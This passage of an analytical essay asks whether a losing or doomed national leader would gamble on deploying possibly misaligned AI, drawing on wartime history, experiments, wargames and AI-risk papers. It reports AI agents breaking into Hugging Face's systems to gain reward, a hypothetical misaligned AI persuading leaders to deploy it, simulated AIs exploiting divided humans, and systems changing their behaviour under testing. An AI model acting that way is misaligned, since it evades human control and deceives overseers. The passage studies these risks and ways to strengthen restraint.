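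*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* also describes extensive evidence from other disasters that survivors help one another, sometimes at risk to themselves. In a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, the old and infirm received more help than the able-bodied. Survivors are especially likely to help people they know, which fits the narrow concern of the American legislators who opposed conscription only while their own sons could be drafted.

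#### What the captains did

Captains are the closest counterpart to rulers because they give the orders and can often save themselves by neglecting their duty. Nine of the 16 went down with their ships. Captains survived at a lower rate than their crews, as we would expect if they stayed behind to help, but with so few captains the difference could easily be due to chance.

The captains' individual stories also show that survival is weak evidence of motive. Witnesses said that the captain of the Princess Victoria made no attempt to save himself. When the American steamer Arctic sank in 1854, Captain James Luce stayed aboard and went under with the ship, but he surfaced and lived. The captain of the Soviet liner Admiral Nakhimov had retired to his cabin before the collision that sank it in 1986. He survived, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Fear of punishment gives a captain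 who expects a trial on shore a selfish reason to do his duty, but it gives a ruler who expects execution a selfish reason not to give up.

Captains' orders also seem to have affected who survived. Women had a clear survival advantage over men on only two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, and both captains had ordered that women and children go first. Officers on the Titanic reportedly fired at men who disobeyed. In the 16 less-studied wrecks, Elinder and Erixson estimate that this order improved women's chances relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points, but the estimate is uncertain because only three of those captains gave the order. Luce was one of the three, and his order was meant to protect people, unlike the orders for destruction that Speer and other German officials had kept Hitler from carrying out. Luce's subordinates defeated it anyway. Crewmen and male passengers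 took most of the places in the Arctic's boats, and no woman or child survived.

### Thinking about posterity

If concern for reputation restrains leaders, reminding people of how others will remember them should make them more generous. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, tested this on 312 Americans recruited online, according to Pacific Standard's *He Was a Fine Man—He Recycled*. Half of them first wrote a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. Participants could then give part of a $10 bonus to an environmental charity. Grist's *Is legacy the key to climate action?* reports that the essay writers gave an average of $3.34, compared with $2.31 for the others. Some 70% of the essay writers gave something, compared with 61% of the others.

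Later studies had similar results. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues used a game in which groups contribute money to prevent dangerous climate change. Messages about leaving a good legacy made players more willing to make sacrifices when the benefits would go to future generations instead of themselves. Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) list several other experiments with positive results, but call the evidence on such approaches suggestive and limited.

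The essay writers gave up about a dollar more than the others, so the effect is weak evidence about whether thoughts of posterity could outweigh the fear of death. Thinking about posterity could also push a ruler in a different direction. An American asked about future generations in a survey on the environment will probably think of being remembered as kind or responsible, whereas Hitler wanted to be remembered for fighting on.

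#### How bad does extinction seem?

A leader who might cause human extinction would also need to see it as much worse than an ordinary disaster. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British and American public and British students to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People generally ranked extinction as the worst, but only about a quarter thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

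The participants seem to have been thinking mainly about the people who would die, rather than the generations who would never exist. About half found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, or when Schubert and colleagues asked them to consider the long-term consequences. About three-quarters did so when humanity would otherwise have had a very good future.

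These answers count against the idea that everyone is deeply attached to posterity. As with Timmerman's objection to Scheffler, though, that matters less when a catastrophe would also kill everyone now alive. The danger is greater if the leader believes that defeat will kill most of the nation, because losing the rest of humanity may then seem a smaller additional loss than it really is. The participants were also in no danger when they judged the outcomes, and had nothing to gain from preferring one of them.

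### From volunteers to rulers

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is their small stakes. A volunteer usually gives up only a little money to hurt someone, whereas a secure ruler could lose a great deal by doing so. But a ruler who is about to die may also have almost nothing to lose by causing destruction, so the experiments may be more realistic in this respect than they first appear.

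A bigger problem is that the harm in these experiments is small. Many people who would destroy a stranger's winnings would never kill anyone, so a 30% rate of destruction doesn't imply a 30% chance that a fallen ruler would use nerve gas. The experiments also don't show that ordinary people are as spiteful as the leader in the earlier example, where σ = 1 meant hating a rival's victory as much as one's own death.

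Rulers also differ from volunteers before anyone threatens them. Dictators have often fought or killed their way to power, so they may be more willing to harm others and less afraid of risk than the average participant. If one person in a hundred would choose catastrophe, their choices would barely show in the results of an experiment with a few hundred participants, but one such person in charge of a powerful AI system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A ruler's position may also make that choice less likely, since rulers usually have time to think and advisers who can object, whereas participants often decide alone within minutes.

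Experiments on volunteers are more likely to predict the direction of an effect in rulers than its size. Like the players in the joy-of-destruction game, Saddam held back in 1991 against enemies who could retaliate but not against people who couldn't.

None of these experiments gave people the choice that a doomed leader would face. Researchers could do so by offering a gamble to participants who were about to lose all their earnings. The gamble would have a small chance of restoring the participant's money and a small chance of wiping out everyone else's earnings and a donation to a charity the participant had chosen. By varying the size of the donation, the researchers could measure how much people had to care about something else before they refused the gamble and accepted their own loss.

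## Whether restraint would extend to a gamble on misaligned AI

The leaders in the historical cases could usually sacrifice one thing they cared about for another. Hitler gave up living Germans for his legend, and Castro was ready to lose Cuba to protect the socialist bloc. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would rule out such trades, because it would destroy family, dynasty, nation and cause together, along with anyone who could remember the leader. A catastrophe that left people alive but permanently powerless would be little better, because the survivors would remember the leader as the one who switched the system on.

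This is a good reason to expect more restraint over AI than over a demolition order or a stock of nerve gas. How much more depends on what the leader would lose in an ordinary defeat. At the odds used earlier (a one-in-five chance of victory and a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe), a leader who cares only about humanity and their own life refuses to gamble if λ is above 2. Such a leader would die to spare humanity a 50% chance of destruction, and many people would say they would too. But suppose the leader also values a dynasty as much as their own life, and defeat would end it. The leader then has twice as much to gain from the gamble, and refuses only if λ is above 4.

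### Extinction or defeat

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that leaders might well take the gamble. Military leaders could estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing the war. Because people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for existence, Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders may accept a 10% chance of human extinction, a risk they would never consider in peacetime.

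They don't give the AI's chance of winning. If it wins whenever it stays under control, the chance is 90%, and the earlier model then gives very different results for leaders who care about their family and leaders who care about humanity. A leader whose family could live safely abroad (D = 0.9) would refuse only with a λ above 890, which means being willing to die to spare the family a 0.1% chance of death, and hardly anyone is that devoted. The threshold is so high because victory would make the family slightly better off, and at 90% odds this small gain almost cancels the risk of losing them. Humanity gains nothing from the leader's victory, so a leader who cares about humanity would refuse with a λ above 8.9, which means being willing to die to spare it an 11% chance of extinction. Concern for humanity could therefore still restrain a leader with a weapon this effective, while love of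 family would be almost useless as a restraint.

The 10% and 99% are illustrations rather than estimates. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War as a precedent, because fear of falling behind drove both superpowers to build arsenals that they knew could destroy them both. They also cite President Kennedy's reported view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he believed that at the time, he ran a much greater risk than 10%, although he stood to lose little more than office by backing down. But he and Khrushchev also made concessions to end the danger.

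*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a later essay by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the slogan "Better dead than Red". The essay suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. The slogan is poor evidence of what governments do. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, and neither used its nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. But those wars did not threaten either country's existence or its leaders' lives, so they don't settle what a doomed leader would do.

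In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of the same philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, make the opposing case that racing to build artificial general intelligence is in no country's interest, including the likely winner's. Racing leaves less time for safety research, the winner may not gain lasting dominance, and a country that races encourages its rivals to do the same. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible.

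Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what is good for a nation. A nation usually survives a lost war, but its leader may not, so a gamble that is foolish for the country can still appeal to the person who decides. The leader's interests differ most from the nation's when the leader is doomed.

### How this gamble differs from earlier ones

The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb could do, but there is no comparable proof of the danger of misaligned AI. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. Experts also disagree about the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40% thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. A leader who wants to gamble could therefore easily find a qualified adviser who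 considers the system safe.

This difference makes a gamble more likely, and the historical evidence for it is good. Hirohito and his generals each read the American note of August 1945 in the way that suited them, and López punished officers who brought him bad news. The danger may become harder to deny, though. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of this incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. But nobody died, so a hopeful leader could take the incident as proof that people can contain such systems.

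The harm may also come late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first general AI might not be dangerously misaligned, and that a catastrophe could happen long after people have learned to rely on such systems. Suppose the one-in-ten risk is that the AI wins the war and turns on humanity twenty years later. An elderly leader would then escape execution 30% of the time instead of 20%. Ignoring the family's extra years, the threshold for the leader with a safe family rises from 2.9 to 4.3. Delay might give people time to notice and correct the problem, unless the system hid its aims. Nobody knows how quickly a misaligned system would act, so all of this rests on argument.

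A leader may never face a single moment of decision, either. In a fictional scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues, military officials insist for years on keeping a "human in the loop", but gradually give up that control because they don't trust their adversaries to keep it. A false alarm then starts a war that is over before anyone understands it. Hitler had to issue a written order that his subordinates could read and resist. A leader losing an automated war might only have to approve one more exception to the rules, which is easier to do and to excuse.

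Unlike earlier weapons, an AI system might influence the decision to use it. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined in 2016 that a misaligned AI might send its own code and building instructions to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. The best targets would be governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and a doomed leader heads such a government. The system could also promise to protect the leader's children or restore the nation. Nobody could enforce that promise afterwards, but it would give a leader who still cares about them a reason to switch the system on.

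The evidence for this danger is mixed. Researchers have already observed deception in AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues cite Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But winning an argument with a volunteer is much easier than convincing a suspicious head of state, who has survived partly by doubting people who offer help. A leader with no other hope, though, strongly wants to be convinced.

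Carrying out the decision may take fewer people. Speer could obstruct the demolitions because thousands of Germans had to take part in them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall two Soviet officers whose judgement may have prevented nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a submarine's captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at an early-warning centre, correctly judged that reports of incoming American missiles were a false alarm. An automated force might have nobody in either man's position.

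Automation could also weaken a leader's concern for reputation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that commanders could blame violations of the laws of war on software failures. But a powerful AI system needs data centres, electricity and engineers, and the engineers could refuse to cooperate. The number of people who could stop a leader would fall, but probably not to zero, at least at first.

Limited access to AI currently helps safety. The United States and China lead its development, and their leaders are unlikely to face an invading army. Rulers in Gaddafi's or Assad's position have had no comparable technology. Rendall and colleagues expect this protection to weaken in the long run, as better algorithms allow more actors to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A small country could also buy or steal a system that it could not have built.

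Finally, some people would not see humanity's replacement as a catastrophe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that people who want superintelligent entities to replace humanity might release a dangerous system on purpose. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

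Someone with this view gives a catastrophe a value above 0. Suppose a leader cares about the future of intelligent life, which would keep 0.9 of its value after a defeat and 0.7 if AI replaced humanity. At the usual odds, the expected gain from victory equals the expected loss from catastrophe, so concern for the future, however strong, gives the leader no reason to refuse the gamble. Some AI researchers support the view, but no head of government is known to share it, so it matters more for the people who build and operate the systems.

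### What players have done in simulations

Simulation games provide the most direct evidence, because players make decisions about dangerous AI while competing with rivals. In Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 of these games over four years. They report that racing tended to make the simulated world less stable, and that good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold.

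These observations come from the facilitators' experience rather than from a count of each team's choices, so they can't show how often a losing team took a dangerous gamble. The game's designers also decided how dangerous racing would be, so the disasters in the game are weaker evidence than the players' willingness to race.

A government that is falling behind might also attack the source of its rival's lead instead of deploying an unsafe AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all exports of computer chips to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Such an attack could start a war, which could in turn put a leader in a doomed position.

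The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs its own exercises. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one of them. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, and Adler rolled dice to determine its goals. The other players had to decide how far to trust a system that might not share human values, which is close to the doomed leader's problem.

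Two other AI Futures exercises had opposite results. In one, the American government took the danger seriously and proposed pausing AI development. China was behind and would probably have lost a race, so it was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the other exercise, China's government was the competent and worried one. It regarded both human extinction and American domination as unacceptable, but it had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and would not slow down. Missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. The AIs won easily by exploiting conflicts between the human players, who by then all depended on AI advisers. The participants were not sure that real systems would be as persuasive.

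In both exercises, the weaker side had a reason to be cautious, but its caution prevented disaster only when the stronger side was cautious too. The players were assigned these attitudes, so the exercises can't show whether a real losing government would share them. The players also represented whole governments rather than individuals awaiting execution, and they personally lost nothing when their side did badly.

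### When existing people would accept the risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk from superintelligence would be worthwhile for people who are already alive. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the system kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

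(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The calculation leaves out future generations, and it describes life expectancy rather than what anyone ought to do.

Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have more to gain from an early launch because they have less to lose. A doomed leader is an extreme case. A leader who expects to be executed in a month, but would live another 20 years after a victory, increases their life expectancy by taking any gamble with more than a 0.4% chance of success. That threshold is nearly as low as the indifferent leader's in the earlier model, who gambles on any chance at all.

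In many of Bostrom's more detailed scenarios, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before using it fully. A pause of a few months or years would remove much of the risk, because researchers could learn a great deal from studying the finished system. A leader whose capital will fall in a fortnight cannot wait that long, and has to choose between using the system in its most dangerous state and not using it. A doomed leader would therefore tend to take a worse gamble than a dying patient with the same selfish outlook.

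Bostrom accepts that people care about more than their own survival. An old person with a beloved grandchild, for instance, may prefer a later launch. Bostrom thinks such concerns might roughly cancel out across the population, since young people also love parents and grandparents who can't wait long. They don't cancel out for a doomed leader, because nearly everyone the leader loves can expect to outlive the leader. Concern for these people favours caution unless defeat would endanger them too.

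In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply accepted that people have such preferences. The mathematician Olle Häggström shows how strong they can be. In *Full speed ahead*, he rejects the case for rushing to superintelligence as "abhorrent", even though he is 58, an age at which the best launch date under Bostrom's selfish calculation is earlier than it is for most people. But Häggström was not about to be executed, and giving up a speculative chance of a very long life is easier than giving up the only chance of surviving the month.

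### What secure leaders have said

In November 2026 several heads of government said that humans must remain in control of AI. According to China's account of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's talks in Shenzhen, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement from the talks included this. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

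These statements are little evidence of how any of the three would behave in desperate circumstances. None was facing ruin when they spoke, and a secure leader gives up almost nothing by favouring human control. The principle also does not rule out the gamble, because a leader who deploys a dangerous system hopes to keep control of it. Trump had taken a different tone only two months earlier. Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he thought losing the race would be very damaging.

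The statements could still matter later, because an official ordered to remove the last human check could point to a public promise, and other governments would have a standard for judging a breach. Rendall and colleagues are sceptical about similar assurances on nuclear weapons. They think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

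The heads of AI companies have been more open about accepting risk. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and his company has continued to build more powerful systems. Elon Musk of xAI said the same year that he expected AI to be good for humanity, but that he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

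Musk's remark is the closest of these to indifference, though an offhand comment at a product launch shows little about what he would do. Amodei's position is compatible with strong concern for humanity. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he and Sam Altman of OpenAI believe a more democratic world depends on democracies developing powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Someone who expects others to build the technology anyway may think staying out would make the world more dangerous, as in Tan's model of shared catastrophe. These executives show that people who are not doomed can take a serious risk of catastrophe while believing they are acting for everyone's benefit. A losing leader could make the same argument and would have a much stronger motive to believe it.

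### What might strengthen restraint

In the earlier model, a good enough offer of exile stops even a leader who cares about nobody from gambling. Less generous offers help too. If the enemy promised prison instead of execution, and the leader valued life in prison at only 0.05, the threshold for the leader with a safe family would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1. International courts do not impose the death penalty, so they could make a gamble less likely in some cases, even though Krcmaric's findings suggest that they have discouraged leaders from going into exile.

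One objection to lenient exits is that they reward wrongdoing. Victims see the person responsible for their suffering live in comfort, and other rulers learn that they can commit crimes and escape punishment. Krcmaric later argued that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from starting atrocities, even though it traps those who have already committed them. Rulers would also have a reason to acquire a dangerous AI system and threaten to use it if doing so could secure them a safe retirement.

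Governments could reduce these drawbacks by making the same offer to any leader who gives up power without deploying such a system, not just to those who make threats. They could also guarantee only the leader's life and physical safety, and still seize stolen money and publish a full account of the crimes. That would not satisfy every victim, but if the alternative is a real risk to everyone alive, the case for leniency is much stronger than for an ordinary dictator, who can harm only a country or a region by fighting to the end.

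An offer of leniency also fails if the leader doesn't believe it, and rulers have had less reason to believe such offers since Nigeria handed over Charles Taylor. A promise from a host like Russia, which Western governments cannot easily pressure, is more credible, even if the arrangement is unattractive.

Guarantees for a leader's family or nation increase what would survive defeat, and can even turn the leader's concern for them from a reason to gamble into a reason for restraint. Suppose a leader cares mainly about the nation and expects it to keep half its value after defeat. At the usual odds, concern for the nation favours the gamble. If the enemy raised that expectation to 90% by convincing the leader that it would not annex territory or punish civilians, the same concern would restrain any leader with a λ above 2.9.

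Family guarantees raise fewer moral problems than exile for the leader, since many relatives have done nothing wrong. They are also easier to make credible, because the safety of children who already live in a neutral country doesn't depend on the enemy keeping its promise. They wouldn't help with a leader who wants the family to keep ruling, unless the enemy would allow that.

Credible evidence of danger would help differently, by correcting a leader who underestimates the risk. The main difficulty is trust, because an enemy that is winning has an obvious interest in saying that the leader's last weapon is too dangerous to use. Even allies may disagree about what the same events mean. In four sessions of a RAND exercise, players acted as the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that they favoured incompatible responses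 depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

Tests of the system itself may not settle how risky it is. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% risk of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 10% of the time, and one with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The safer system would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time and the more dangerous one 51% of the time, so three passes would hardly help a leader to tell them apart. The difference matters because, at a 20% risk, the threshold for the leader with a safe family is 1.25 instead of 2.9. Real tests may be even less informative because, as Rendall and colleagues note, advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

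Rendall and colleagues recommend that rival countries work together on AI safety, which might succeed even if treaties to restrict AI fail. Scientists from both sides would then have studied the dangers before a war began, and each government could consult its own experts. The research should also make the systems safer. However, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors may accept larger risks than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall danger.

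The earlier model illustrates how this could happen. If better techniques halved the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, the threshold for the leader with a safe family would rise from 2.9 to 8. Leaders between those figures would have refused before but would now gamble. Each gamble would be half as dangerous, but if leaders took more than twice as many, the total risk would increase. Better knowledge of how dangerous a system is doesn't have this drawback when the leader has been underestimating the risk.

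Requiring several people to approve the decision would protect against a leader whom none of the other measures could sway. But the number of people matters less than who they are. Two officers agreed to fire the torpedo in 1962, but a third objected. López executed or imprisoned anyone who might have opposed him, and Anami deferred to his emperor against his own judgement. The most useful approvers would have a future after the leader's fall, like Speer, and jobs the leader could not take away at short notice. A company that runs the system from another country might qualify, as might an ally whose consent is technically necessary.

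Technical safeguards have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues propose having a trustworthy AI with no goals of its own estimate the danger of another system's actions and block those above an agreed level of risk. A doomed leader who controlled this safeguard could raise the permitted level of risk or turn the safeguard off. It would restrain such a leader only if other people already controlled it before the war started going badly.
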